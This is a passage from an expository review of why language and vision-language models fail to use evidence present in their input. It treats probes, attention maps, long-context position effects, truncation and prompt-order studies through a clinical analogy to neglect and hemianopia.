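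One test asked which of two pictures had the same art style as a third. Liu, Kamath and colleagues averaged the values for each picture and chose the option whose average was more similar to that of the third picture. They compared these choices with the model's answers to the same 234 questions. The model was right on 53.8% of them, barely better than guessing. On another 33.3%, the model was wrong but the choice based on averages was right. The researchers conclude that the model had the information it needed on a third of the questions and did not use it.

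Some of that third is due to chance. With two options, a method with no information would still be right on about half of the questions the model got wrong. Both the model and the comparison were wrong on 12.9% of the questions. If the comparison's errors there were due to chance, it was probably also right by chance on about as many questions. That leaves about 20% of the questions on which the comparison had information that the model did not use. The same correction reduces the figure for a test of visual similarity from 18.5% to about 16%.

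The researchers also supplied the method by choosing to average the values and compare the averages, which is most of what the question requires. The values may contain plenty of information about style even if the model has no procedure for comparing the style of two images. In that case, the ability to compare is missing even though the input is intact. The test shows more convincingly than a trained probe would that the information is present, but it doesn't show whether the model can use it.

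Liu, Kamath and colleagues also showed that a cue can change the information inside a model. They put a short text before a picture of a road and measured how well the image values separated the objects in the picture. For highways at night, a sentence that correctly described the setting raised the score from 63.4 to 68.2. An irrelevant sentence about croissants and tea, used as a sham cue, gave 63.2, and a description of a city street in daytime gave 62.1, so the content of the cue mattered. If a model answers correctly after such a cue, the cue may have improved what the model extracted from the image as well as its use of what was already there.

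The researchers also stopped text tokens from drawing on image patches whose keys were almost the same for every picture. When they did this in the last ten layers, the model's score on a test of whether it reports objects that are not in the image rose from 78.1 to 81.2. Doing it in early layers made the model much worse. These results show that the blocked information had been affecting the answers, sometimes for the worse. But the blocked information was not about art style, so the experiment does not show whether the model could have used its information about art style.

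### Looking at the right place and reading what is there

Attention weights are easier to collect than probe results, and for images they can be plotted as maps that resemble eye-tracking records. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, compared such maps with regions people had marked as containing the answer. Attention in the early layers went mostly to the question text. In deeper layers, the marked regions received much more attention than the rest of the image, even when the model's answer was wrong.

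With the best layers and some filtering, a randomly chosen patch from a marked region scored higher on these maps than one from elsewhere about 79 to 85% of the time, depending on the model. High attention to a region doesn't show that the model read it correctly. It could attend strongly to the line with the total on a receipt and still misread a digit.

Liu, Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether the maps could help the model. They used about 100 marked examples to find the layers whose attention best matched the marked regions. For each new question, they averaged the attention in those layers, smoothed the result and darkened the image wherever attention was low. A patch with a score of zero kept half its brightness. The model then answered the question using the altered image.

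Darkening part of the image raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models. Just telling the models to attend to the visual evidence raised it by about 0.1 points. Darkening adds no detail to the part that stays bright, so when an answer changed from wrong to right, the model could probably already read that part.

For four of the eight models, technical problems prevented the researchers from extracting attention maps, so they used maps from another model, Qwen2.5-VL. Improvement in those four shows that they could use the region once it was pointed out to them, but not that they had already found it. The other four used maps from their own model family, so their results are better evidence that a model had located information and failed to use it. They improved by about 5.5 points on average, nearly the same as the group with borrowed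 maps.

Darkening the rest of the image also removes competing details, so the improvement may not come only from pointing to the evidence. If a document contains several dates and only one remains easy to see, the model is more likely to give that one. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) show how strong such competition can be. They altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked five models to count the stripes. All five had been right about the original pictures, but they averaged 17% on the altered ones, and about three-quarters of their answers gave the usual number. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 points, but the models were still wrong more often than right.

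A good sham cue for the darkening experiment would brighten an equally large region in the wrong place. A comparison with two earlier ways of highlighting images is a partial substitute. The earlier methods identified the marked regions less accurately and improved the answers less, by about 2.2 and 4.4 points. We would expect this if highlighting the right place matters, though the methods also differ in other ways.

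The size of the improvement is also a reason for caution. Before the change, the models gave an exactly correct answer about 64% of the time on average, so a gain of 5.67 points corrects roughly one in six errors. Some of the remaining errors may be correct answers in different words, and a better method of highlighting might correct more. But this experiment does not show that the models had found usable information in most of the cases they got wrong.

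### A result that would show the information is usable

The most direct test would change only the information the probe found and check whether the model's answer changes. Suppose the model correctly answers a question from document 12 in the task with 30 documents. A researcher could alter the activations so that they indicate document 20, without changing the prompt. If the model then gives the corresponding answer from document 20, later layers can use the position. If the answer doesn't change, the probe may have detected a pattern that those layers don't use.

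The researcher could then take questions the model gets wrong and strengthen whichever position the probe reads. The researcher should use the probe's reading even when it is wrong, because it comes from the model's own activations, whereas an answer key would supply the right position from outside. The change should carry only a position, because one that directly made the right words more likely would supply the answer. A random change of the same size would serve as the sham cue, like the random directions in the experiment by Venhoff and colleagues.

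If strengthening the position corrects many answers and the random change does not, the model had usable information that it wasn't using. For those questions, its ability to answer from a document it has located is unattended, not missing. Someone without access to the activations would still need to know whether an ordinary prompt could produce the same change, which this result would not show. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that darkening the image helped when an instruction to look at the evidence did not, so a model can respond to one way of directing it but not another.

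A negative result would be harder to interpret. The researcher may have changed the activations in the wrong layer, or too late for the model to find the answer in the document. The change may also have been too weak, or so strong that it disrupted other processing. Before concluding that the model can't use the position, the researcher should show that the same change works on questions the model normally gets right.

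## When the evidence is in the prompt and the answer is still wrong

All evaluators can edit a model's prompt, even though few can edit its activations. They can therefore study failures in which the prompt contained the evidence and the model still answered wrongly. These failures are the closest match to neglect, because missing input can't explain them. The model may have failed to pick out the right passage, or it may have picked it out and reasoned badly with it. A cue that points to the passage should correct the first kind of failure but do little for the second.

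### One question with four amounts of evidence

*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) tests small open models on the same questions in four conditions, with the same scoring each time. The no-evidence prompt contains only the question. The full-context prompt adds a long text that mixes the supporting passages with irrelevant ones. The retrieved prompt instead adds the three pieces of that text that a simple search program ranks highest for the question. The isolated-evidence prompt adds only the passages that the dataset marks as supporting the answer.

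The no-evidence score shows how much the model can answer from training or by guessing. The gain from no evidence to isolated evidence shows how much the evidence can help. Any drop from isolated evidence to full context shows how much of that help the model loses when the passages are part of a long text. A low score with retrieved text is ambiguous, since the search program may have left out a passage the model needed. Xia combines three of the scores into the share of the possible benefit that the model recovers from the full text:

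*R* = (*F* − *N*) / (*I* − *N*),

where *F* is the score with the full context, *N* with no evidence and *I* with isolated evidence. Suppose two models both score 0.60 with the full context and 0.90 with isolated evidence, but one scores 0.10 with no evidence and the other 0.50. The first recovers 63% of the benefit and the second only 25%, although their ordinary test scores are identical.

The table gives results for 200 artificial questions and 200 from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

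| Model and questions | No evidence | Full context | Retrieved | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, artificial | 0.000 | 0.538 | 0.975 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-14B, artificial | 0.008 | 0.526 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Gemma3-12B, artificial | 0.000 | 0.514 | 0.845 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HotpotQA | 0.241 | 0.733 | 0.590 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 0.301 | 0.689 | 0.558 | 0.795 |
| Gemma3-12B, HotpotQA | 0.291 | 0.668 | 0.561 | 0.791 |

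On the artificial questions, the models lost almost half of the possible benefit when the evidence was part of a long text. On HotpotQA they lost much less. They also did better there with the full context than with retrieved text, probably because the search program missed some of the passages. Better search programs narrowed this gap but did not close it.

For some groups of HotpotQA questions, isolated evidence did not improve the score, so *R* has no meaning and Xia leaves those groups out. All of them consisted of comparison questions, on which the models scored 0.70 or more without any evidence. An evaluator who looked only at the full-context score would have credited the models with reading the text.

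Xia also varied the length of the artificial texts and placed the evidence at ten evenly spaced positions. For Qwen2.5-14B, *R* was 0.999 at 4,000 tokens, 0.599 at 8,000, 0.301 at 16,000 and 0.163 at 32,000. Qwen3-14B had nearly the same results. *R* would fall in much the same way if the models had received only the last 5,000 tokens or so, which would include the evidence in about 60% of the 8,000-token texts, 30% of the 16,000-token texts and 15% of the longest ones. Xia set the software to accept 32,768 tokens, so most of the texts should have fit, and the models may have received the earlier parts but made little use of them. But the scores can't rule out that the software cut off the beginning. In that case, the models never received any evidence placed there, and the failure would resemble hemianopia more than neglect. One way to check is to ask the model to repeat the start of the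 text.

### Evidence that a search could reach

*MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that must remember facts about a user across many conversations. The questions ask what a fact is now, what it was earlier, or how it changed; one such fact is the user's job. Three of the 13 systems put the whole conversation history in the prompt. The other ten search the history or a store of notes, then pass what they find to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which writes the answer.

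To see where failures came from, Long and colleagues took 300 questions and checked whether a simple search program could find the conversation that contained the evidence. It missed the conversation for 21 questions. Of the other 279, the original answer was right for 59 and wrong for 220, so wrong answers despite findable evidence were about ten times as common as search misses. Across the 13 systems, between 193 and 246 of the 279 answers were wrong.

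Long and colleagues then took the questions each system had failed even though it could reach the evidence, and put that evidence in the prompt. Between 80 and 84% of the answers became correct, so most of the failed questions were answerable, but about a fifth of the answers stayed wrong. Results were similar on a separate set of 120 questions chosen mostly for their difficulty.

This does not quite prove that the systems had usable evidence and ignored it. "Reachable" means that a stand-in search program found the right conversation, so a system that uses its own search may never have had the relevant sentence in its prompt. The three systems that read the whole history avoid this problem, and they failed 80 to 83% of the 279 questions. But when Long and colleagues supplied the evidence, GPT-4o mini wrote all the answers. The test therefore shows that a different model could answer from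 the evidence, but not whether those three systems could.

Questions with a false premise provide better evidence. A user might refer to a job they never had, and the assistant has to correct them from memory. One of the systems, Mem0, passes about ten stored facts to GPT-4o mini. Long and colleagues examined 40 of these questions from one user and found a highly relevant fact among the top three for 32 of them. Across all users, however, GPT-4o mini corrected the false premise only 14.6% of the time and usually declined to answer. When Gemini 3 Flash answered from Mem0's facts instead, it corrected the premise 59.8% of the time, so the facts were often sufficient, at least for another model.

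In a smaller test with three users, Long and colleagues showed GPT-4o mini the search program's score for how well each fact matched the question. Corrections rose from 13.3% to 26.3%. The scores contain no part of the answer, so they are a cue, and the result suggests that some of the failures were unattended capability. The scores may also have made the model more willing to contradict the user, even if it had already noticed the right fact. Random scores would make a good sham cue.

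### Length without distraction

When a model is given only the relevant evidence, it no longer has to find that evidence, and the prompt is much shorter. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate these effects. They took short problems in math, programming and general knowledge, split each into evidence and a question, and inserted filler between the two.

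Using essays as filler, they first asked the model to repeat the evidence and the question word for word, to check whether the evidence had reached it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems that filler had stretched to 30,000 tokens. It repeated the short versions about as reliably, but its accuracy at solving the problems fell by 24.2% when they were lengthened. This rules out cut-off text as the cause of the drop, though cut-off text could explain Xia's results. It doesn't show that the model selected the evidence while solving the problem, because the model repeated the evidence in a separate task that told it to find exactly that text. Similarly, a patient with neglect may name a letter on the left when asked to, but ignore it otherwise.

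Du and colleagues therefore replaced the essays with blank spaces to make the filler less distracting. Accuracy still fell on every task, by up to 48 points at 30,000 spaces. When they moved the evidence next to the question and put the spaces before both, accuracy fell by up to 20 points.

Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short problem. The only difference was that the model treated the two as 30,000 tokens apart. Llama's accuracy still fell from 86.1% to 66.5% on grade-school math and from 57.3% to 7.3% on programming. Mistral 7B, another small model, fell from 64.5% to 49.4% on the math.

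A simple attention account can't explain these results, because the model had nothing to attend to except the evidence. It could still have used the wrong parts of the evidence. In one task, the evidence lists the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three, so some of Llama's fall from 97% to 47% may come from adding the wrong ones. A short math problem leaves far less room for that mistake. Du and colleagues suggest that the results stem from a bias in how models learn to handle position during training.

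In one of their examples, the problem states that *x*1 is 100, *x*2 equals *x*1, and *x*3 equals *x*2 + 46, and asks for *x*3. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly writes that *x*2 is 100, but then says it can't find *x*3 because it doesn't have the value of *x*2. The model had selected the evidence and worked out the value it needed, but did not use that value in the next step.

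The effect was smaller and less regular in larger models. With blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the three variables perfectly at every length. On grade-school math with 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained about 6. A Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on the multiple-choice problems. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably often declined to answer or used a format that the scoring rejected. Du and colleagues tested masking only on Llama and Mistral. All of these models are now old, and the results don't show whether current ones have the same weakness.

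### Reciting the evidence before answering

If length itself hurts performance, a shorter prompt should help. Du and colleagues ask the model to recite the relevant evidence from the long text, then give it a new prompt that contains only the recited text and the question.

Reciting helped Mistral most. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the prompt, its accuracy on grade-school math rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. Reciting also raised its accuracy without the essays, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so about 6 of the 31 points may come from restating the problem. GPT-4o gained less on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a benchmark for long prompts. Its largest gain was 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens, and it gained nothing on the easier task at 128,000 tokens.

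The recited text comes from the model itself, so the evaluator has not supplied or selected any evidence. When Mistral succeeds this way, it has both found the evidence and reasoned with it, so its ability to answer those problems from a long text is not missing. But the ability may not be unattended in the sense of needing only a reminder. Telling the model to concentrate on the relevant part would probably not have been enough, because accuracy still fell under masking, which restricts attention to the evidence more strictly than any instruction could.

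The remedy also depends on the model reciting the evidence accurately. In these problems, the evidence is a single block that looks nothing like the essays around it. But in a legal file or a long conversation, a model may not recognize which sentences matter until it has begun to reason, and anything it leaves out of the recitation is missing from the second prompt.

### Clues in the background

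People concentrating on one task often miss something in plain view, a failure psychologists call inattentional blindness. *MixRea* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, for a similar failure. Each of its 2,246 test items has a story containing a clue, a hypothetical question about the story, and four pairs of events to choose from.

In an invented example, a story mentions that dogs make a woman named Ana sneeze, and the question asks what happens if she gets a raise. In the correct pair, she rents a larger apartment and turns down a friend's puppy. One wrong pair fits the raise but contradicts the clue about dogs, because she takes the puppy. Another fits the clue but not the raise, and the last fits the raise but adds something unrelated, such as a new haircut.

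Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.9% of questions correct. It got every question about a story right for only 42.8% of the stories, which Cai and colleagues see as a sign of unstable reasoning. But the lower figure is not separate evidence of a problem, because each story has about three questions, and a model that got 67.9% of unrelated questions right would get three in a row right only 31% of the time.

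Gemini chose an event that didn't fit the question 8.6% of the time and the unrelated event 9.4% of the time. Cai and colleagues count choosing the unrelated event as ignoring the clue. In the remaining wrong answers, about 14% of the total, Gemini chose the event that contradicts the clue. A model that hadn't noticed Ana's sneezing would have no reason to avoid the puppy, so the 9.4% may understate how often Gemini missed the clue. But a model that noticed the clue and drew the wrong conclusion could also choose the puppy, so we can't tell from the choices alone which happened.

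Cai and colleagues also tested the models with the clues stated outright. The models did better than with hidden clues, so failure to notice the clues explains some of the errors. They still did worse than when given only the question or only the clue to handle. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since two inferences that are each right 90% of the time will both be right only about 81% of the time. Combining two requirements may also be harder than meeting either alone, but that is a reasoning problem that a reminder to look for clues would not fix.

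The proposed remedy has the model write questions about each sentence of the story before it answers, which forces it to consider every clue. Across ten models, this raised accuracy by 0.9 to 5.3 points, while asking for step-by-step reasoning changed it by between −1.8 and +2.6 points. We would expect larger gains from writing the questions if the models had mostly been overlooking clues they could easily have used.

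### Supplying the steps a task depends on

Answering a question about an image or video may require several earlier judgments, and a mistake in any of them can make the final answer wrong. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) breaks ten such tasks into 46 steps, records which steps depend on which, and measures 12 models' accuracy on each dependent step in three conditions. *Natural capability* is accuracy with no help, *intrinsic capability* is accuracy when the prompt gives the correct answers to the earlier steps, and *resilience capability* is accuracy when it gives wrong ones.

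In one task, the model has to put several pictures of a scene in the order they were taken. This depends on five other judgments, such as where an object is, which direction the camera is facing and whether anything is moving. Accuracy was 0.27 without help and rose to 0.65 when the prompt supplied only the judgments about camera direction. About half of the failures therefore came from this one step rather than from an inability to reason about time. Models found a different step hardest when each was tested separately, so an evaluator who used those tests to decide which step to work on would have chosen the wrong one.

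The table gives the averages for each type of step. The cognitive ones include counting, arithmetic and explaining causes.

| Type of step | Natural | Intrinsic | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Cognitive steps had the lowest natural capability, but correct answers to the earlier steps eliminated 54% of the errors. For spatial and temporal steps, about three-quarters of the errors remained, which is better evidence of weakness in the steps themselves.

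Wrong answers to earlier steps reduced accuracy on perception, spatial and temporal steps, so the models were using the answers in the prompt. On cognitive steps, wrong answers slightly improved accuracy in 10 of the 12 models. Hu and colleagues think even a wrong answer can give the model a structure to follow. In tasks with numbers, the wrong answers were also close to the right ones, so a model told there were six cars when there were five still had a good estimate.

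Intrinsic capability can show that a model is able to complete a step, but it doesn't show why the model failed the earlier ones, because the supplied answers give it information and don't just remind it to take those steps. Hu and colleagues therefore gave two of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, the questions for the earlier steps without the answers, so the models were told which judgments to make but had to make them on their own. Average accuracy was 0.53 without help, 0.58 with the questions, and 0.71 with the questions and written answers. Pointing out the steps accounted for only 0.05 of the 0.18 gain. Both models could reason at length before answering, so they may already have been trying most of these steps and getting them wrong.

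### Selecting the evidence and reasoning with it

Errors that remain when the prompt contains only the right passages are hard to blame on selection. In Xia's HotpotQA results, the three models scored 0.27 to 0.33 below perfect with the full context. Isolating the evidence raised scores by only 0.03 to 0.12, leaving 63 to 87% of the shortfall, depending on the model. Some of what remained may come from correct answers worded differently or from relevant passages that the dataset failed to mark, but much of it is probably poor reasoning. On the artificial questions, isolation removed 79 to 99% of the shortfall. The main cause of failure can therefore differ between sets of questions, even for the same models.

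Isolating the evidence removes the need to select it but also shortens the prompt, so an error that isolation corrects may not have been a failure of selection. Du and colleagues found that a long prompt can damage a small model's reasoning even when the model can attend only to the evidence. Supplying the evidence corrected about four-fifths of the failures on MemTrace's memory questions, but nobody knows how much of the improvement came from removing the need to select and how much from shortening the prompt.

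Changes that point to evidence without removing the surrounding text give a cleaner estimate of how much selection matters, and their effects have been modest. Showing Mem0's search scores corrected about 15% of GPT-4o mini's failures on false premises. Having models question every sentence of a story added at most 5.3 points. These are weak cues, and a stronger one might have a larger effect. Until someone tests a stronger cue against a sham cue of the same length, the evidence supports a fairly small role for selection in these failures, and a large share of them could still have either cause.

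A model's written reasoning can sometimes show why it got an individual case wrong. If the model states the right fact and then draws a wrong conclusion from it, as in the problem about *x*3, it selected the right evidence and the error is in its reasoning. If the fact never appears, the model may have missed it, but the evaluator can be less sure of this, because models don't write down everything that affects their answers.

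## What a language model has in place of a visual field

The trunk rotation test depends on the edge of a hemianopia being fixed to the retina. A language model has no gaze, midline or retina. Its input is a sequence of tokens that someone arranges anew for each prompt, so the same sentence can come first in one prompt and last in the next. Most of the capabilities evaluators care about, such as finding a flaw in a program, have no location in the input. To copy the clinical design, an evaluator would need a limit that stays in place when the prompt changes.

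### Candidates for a fixed limit

A limit like hemianopia would remove the same part of every input, and no cue could bring it back. Truncation comes closest, because the software may cut off whatever exceeds its length limit, and the model never receives that text.

*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) measures the effect of such a cut on a model that reads a document and outputs a decision. With a limit of 512 tokens, accuracy was 75.1% when the evidence began 400 tokens into the document and 27.7% when it began at 500, about the same as with no evidence. With higher limits, the drop came later in the document. Reminders cannot help the model use a passage beyond the cut, but moving the passage inside the limit can. Anyone who controls the software can change this limit, unlike the edge of a hemianopia.

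With the limit raised to 2,048 tokens, the model received the whole document, but it was still less accurate when the evidence came later. Accuracy averaged 74% for evidence in the first 800 tokens and 53% for evidence at token 1,000 or 1,500. The model had trained with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The later text still had some effect, since 53% is well above the score without evidence. A drop all the way to the no-evidence score is a better sign of truncation than a partial drop like this one.

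Image downsampling also destroys information. Many models shrink a large image before processing it. If a scanned page goes from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, a digit 20 pixels tall becomes 5 pixels tall, and a 3 may look the same as an 8. Telling the model to look carefully can't restore the difference, but cropping the original and enlarging the crop can. The loss affects small details everywhere in the image, not just on one side.

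Tokenization seems to hide the letters inside words. A model may receive "strawberry" as two or three tokens, none of which lists its letters. The evidence only partly supports the common explanation that this is why models miscount letters. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models, all now old, on words of 4 to 10 letters. The models averaged 77% accuracy when counting a given letter, but only 44% when finding its first position and 32% when finding its last. Counting accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the number of tokens in a word. Models were worse at finding the position of a letter in a longer token, so long tokens may obscure the order of letters more than their presence.

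Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for letter counts in the activations of small models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to state how many times a letter appeared in a word, without writing out any reasoning. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Yet probes could read the correct count from the activations at the end of the word more than 80% of the time in most layers, including when the model's answer was wrong. The probes had not just memorized labels, because the test words were not in their training data.

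In the last layers, a habitual answer displaced the correct one. One Qwen model, for example, nearly always answered 1. A count that a probe can read is not necessarily one the model can use. But training had taught the models something about how their tokens are spelled, so the letters were clearly not lost, and the failures look more like interference than missing information about the letters.

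Some attention layers also have fixed limits. In a sliding-window layer, each token can draw only on a set number of recent tokens. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a Xiaomi model in which 39 of the 48 layers have a 128-token window. The other nine can draw on the whole prompt, and the model found facts in texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens nearly 100% of the time. The narrow windows in most layers therefore did not prevent the model from using distant text. In Xiaomi's earlier experiments, a model with 128-token windows did slightly better on several long-text tests than one with no windows, while 512-token windows made results worse. An evaluator could not have predicted these results from the window sizes alone.

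Sparse attention leaves tokens out according to their content. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current one, and the main attention step uses only the highest-scoring tokens. *IndexCache* (2026) gives the number as 2,048, about 3% of a 64,000-token prompt. Each layer makes its own selection for each new token, so a passage that the model skips at one step may be available at the next, and a cue could raise its score. A failure caused by this selection would resemble neglect more than hemianopia.

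### Text that comes before the question

Most language models use causal masking, so each token can draw only on earlier tokens. If a document comes before the question, the model computes the document's activations without any information about what the user will ask, though the document is still available when the model answers. Someone who hears a list of names before learning which one they need is in a similar position.

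Whether the question comes before or after a list changes how a model searches the list. According to *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025), when the question comes first, the model can mark a matching item as it reads and then select the marked item. When researchers transferred the mark to another item, the model tended to choose that one. The same transfer had little effect when the question came last, because the model could not mark matches in advance.

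*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested whether the position of a passage affects accuracy on multiple-choice questions about it. Across 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters, accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage after the question and options. The lower score was almost the same as the score with no passage. The models could still repeat the options accurately, so forgetting the options does not explain the drop. In models without causal masking, where every token can draw on the whole text, the order made almost no difference.

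Ok and Lee also kept the passage first but prevented the model from using it when processing the options. Accuracy fell to 42.5%, which supports their explanation. But this is 12 points lower than the score with the passage last, so the intervention probably hurt accuracy in some other way too. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 of the 14.7 points lost by putting the passage last.

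A user can get a similar benefit by repeating the whole prompt. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tried this with seven models in 70 combinations of model and test. Repetition significantly improved the score in 47 and significantly reduced it in none. The largest gains came on artificial tasks. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21% to 97% when asked to give the 25th name in a list of 50. In the second copy, the model processes each name after reading the question.

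The researchers also added periods until the prompt was as long as the repeated version. This sham cue did not help, so the gain did not come from length alone. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept most of the gain by repeating only the least predictable tokens.

When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 combinations, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in the rest. They point out that written reasoning often begins by restating the question, which gives the model much the same benefit. Causal masking is therefore mainly a concern in tests that require an immediate answer.

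If repetition corrects an answer, the capability was not missing, because the second copy contains nothing new. The failure was not much like neglect either, because the model processed the whole list the first time, but without the question that determined which items were relevant.

### The middle of a long prompt

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models answered well when the evidence was near the start or end of a long prompt and poorly when it was in the middle. This "lost in the middle" effect sounds like a blind area, but newer models have largely overcome it on simple questions. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found no such effect when Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions, even near its input limit. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested models on texts of up to a million characters. On questions that needed one piece of evidence,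 Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% at every length, while GPT-5 scored 94% and GPT-4.1 scored 81% at the longest length. Questions that needed several pieces were harder.

Where a position effect remains, its location depends on the prompt. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that models did worst with evidence in the middle when the prompt filled up to about half of the context window. In longer prompts, the advantage of evidence near the start faded, and models did better the closer the evidence was to the end. The weak region therefore can't be defined by a fixed token position, since a passage 10,000 tokens in is in the middle of a 20,000-token prompt but near the start of a 200,000-token one.

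The effect also differs between models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compares a model's recall of facts near the opening with its recall of facts near the question. Recall is usually better near the question, but in one case it was better near the opening. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the effect varies with the task as well.

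Researchers disagree about the cause. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues mathematically that the design of these models puts the middle at a disadvantage before training starts, and reports that the relative disadvantage grew during the first 100 training steps. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its main title with the 2023 paper, attributes the effect to training on a mix of tasks, some of which require recall of distant text and favor the beginning, while others require recall of recent text and favor the end. Both could be right if training can strengthen or weaken an existing bias. Gemini's results suggest that developers can largely remove the effect for simple facts.

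How a model's performance varies with the position of the evidence can help an evaluator rule out truncation. Xia found that, in 32,000-token prompts, models made the best use of evidence in the last tenth and recovered little of the benefit from early and middle positions. Cutting off the start of the prompt would produce the same pattern. If a model did well at both ends and badly in the middle, a missing start could not be the reason, but the evaluator would still have to check that the software had not cut text from the middle.

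### Describing the left side first

Images have a left and a right, so models that process them might seem to offer a closer match to neglect. In *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues (2025) placed two pictures side by side and asked models to describe the combined image. They showed each of 50 pairs in both arrangements, so neither picture had an advantage. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and AIN, an Arabic model, each described the left picture first in 97% of cases.

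Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that reading direction is not the main cause, since Arabic runs from right to left. But AIN is an existing model that was trained further, so it may have kept a tendency from its earlier training. The 97% figure also covers only these two small models. When the researchers tested the other models, they told them to describe the image in a particular direction.

A patient with neglect leaves things out, so a preference for one order is not neglect. Many English speakers would also start on the left and then go on to describe the right. The experiment's other measure doesn't detect omissions either, because it compares the total length of a left-to-right description with that of a right-to-left one. On pairs of screenshots, GPT-5 Nano wrote about 180 more characters when it had to go from right to left, but this doesn't show how much of the text described each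 side.

Qwen2.5-VL often began on the left even when instructed to begin on the right. It still went on to the right-hand picture, so its failure was in following an instruction about order. The result would be more like neglect if the model omitted an object on the right when there was another on the left, but identified it when it appeared alone or when the model was asked about that side. To test whether the side matters, a researcher would then swap the objects and check whether the omission stayed on the right.

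### Moving the evidence

The nearest behavioral counterpart to trunk rotation is a position-shift test, in which the evaluator moves the evidence within the prompt and checks whether the failure depends on its position. The evidence, the question, and the total length should stay the same, with the question always at the end. The model should be able to answer from a short prompt that contains the evidence, but not without the evidence. The evaluator then repeats the test with different surrounding text and with the question reworded.

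If a model fails on different passages when they are in the same position, regardless of the surrounding text, the failure depends on position. A sudden drop to the score the model gets without the evidence suggests truncation, while a smaller drop suggests that the model received the text but used it poorly. Neither result shows that the capability is missing, because the model can use the same passages in other positions.

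The failure may instead depend on the passage's content. If the model misses a passage only when it is among similar passages, the likely cause is interference. If the model misses it everywhere but uses other passages correctly, it may be unable to interpret that passage. If rewording the question corrects the answer at every position, the model already had access to the evidence. The new wording may have directed it to the evidence, or the old wording may have made an extra demand. A failure that persists through all of these changes could reflect a missing capability, but it doesn't prove one.

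Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, ran a version of this test on nine models. They put a grade-school math problem at the end or in the middle of a long prompt and filled the rest with solved math problems, unsolved math problems or unrelated prose. They also tested whether a second copy would help by putting the problem in the middle twice, or once in the middle and once at the end. The table gives accuracy for five of the models on 8,000-token prompts. The surrounding text was solved problems for Qwen and unsolved problems for the others.

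| Model | End | Middle | Middle, twice | Middle and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 90% | 4% | 4% | 94% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98% | 22% | 70% | 98% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 94% | 40% | 92% | 96% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 86% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 72% | 96% |

All five models could solve the problems when a copy was at the end. A second copy in the middle helped Kimi k2.5 nearly as much, so its failure depended less on where the problem was than on how much it stood out. A second copy in the middle did not help Qwen. Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so small differences mean little.

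The surrounding text often mattered as much as the position. When the filler in a 64,000-token prompt was solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell from 96% with the target problem at the end to 8% with it in the middle. When the filler was unrelated prose, the model did slightly better in the middle. With the solved problems, 98% of its wrong answers matched the answer to one of the other problems. This Xiaomi model can find a fact almost anywhere in a long text, so limited reach is unlikely to explain the errors. It probably took the answers from the wrong problems.

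Qwen also lost about 30 points when the problem was in the middle of 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of unrelated prose, where no other problem could interfere, so position had its own effect on that model. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed no drop at any length when the filler was solved problems, but lost 14 to 22 points when the filler was unsolved ones. An evaluator who tried only one kind of filler would have reached the wrong conclusion about DeepSeek-V3.2.

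Zhang and colleagues moved the whole problem, including its question. A model shown several unsolved problems may have trouble working out which one to answer, which is a different failure from missing a piece of evidence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they call a position effect may be distraction by similar questions. Leaving the question at the end and moving only the facts would reduce this distraction.

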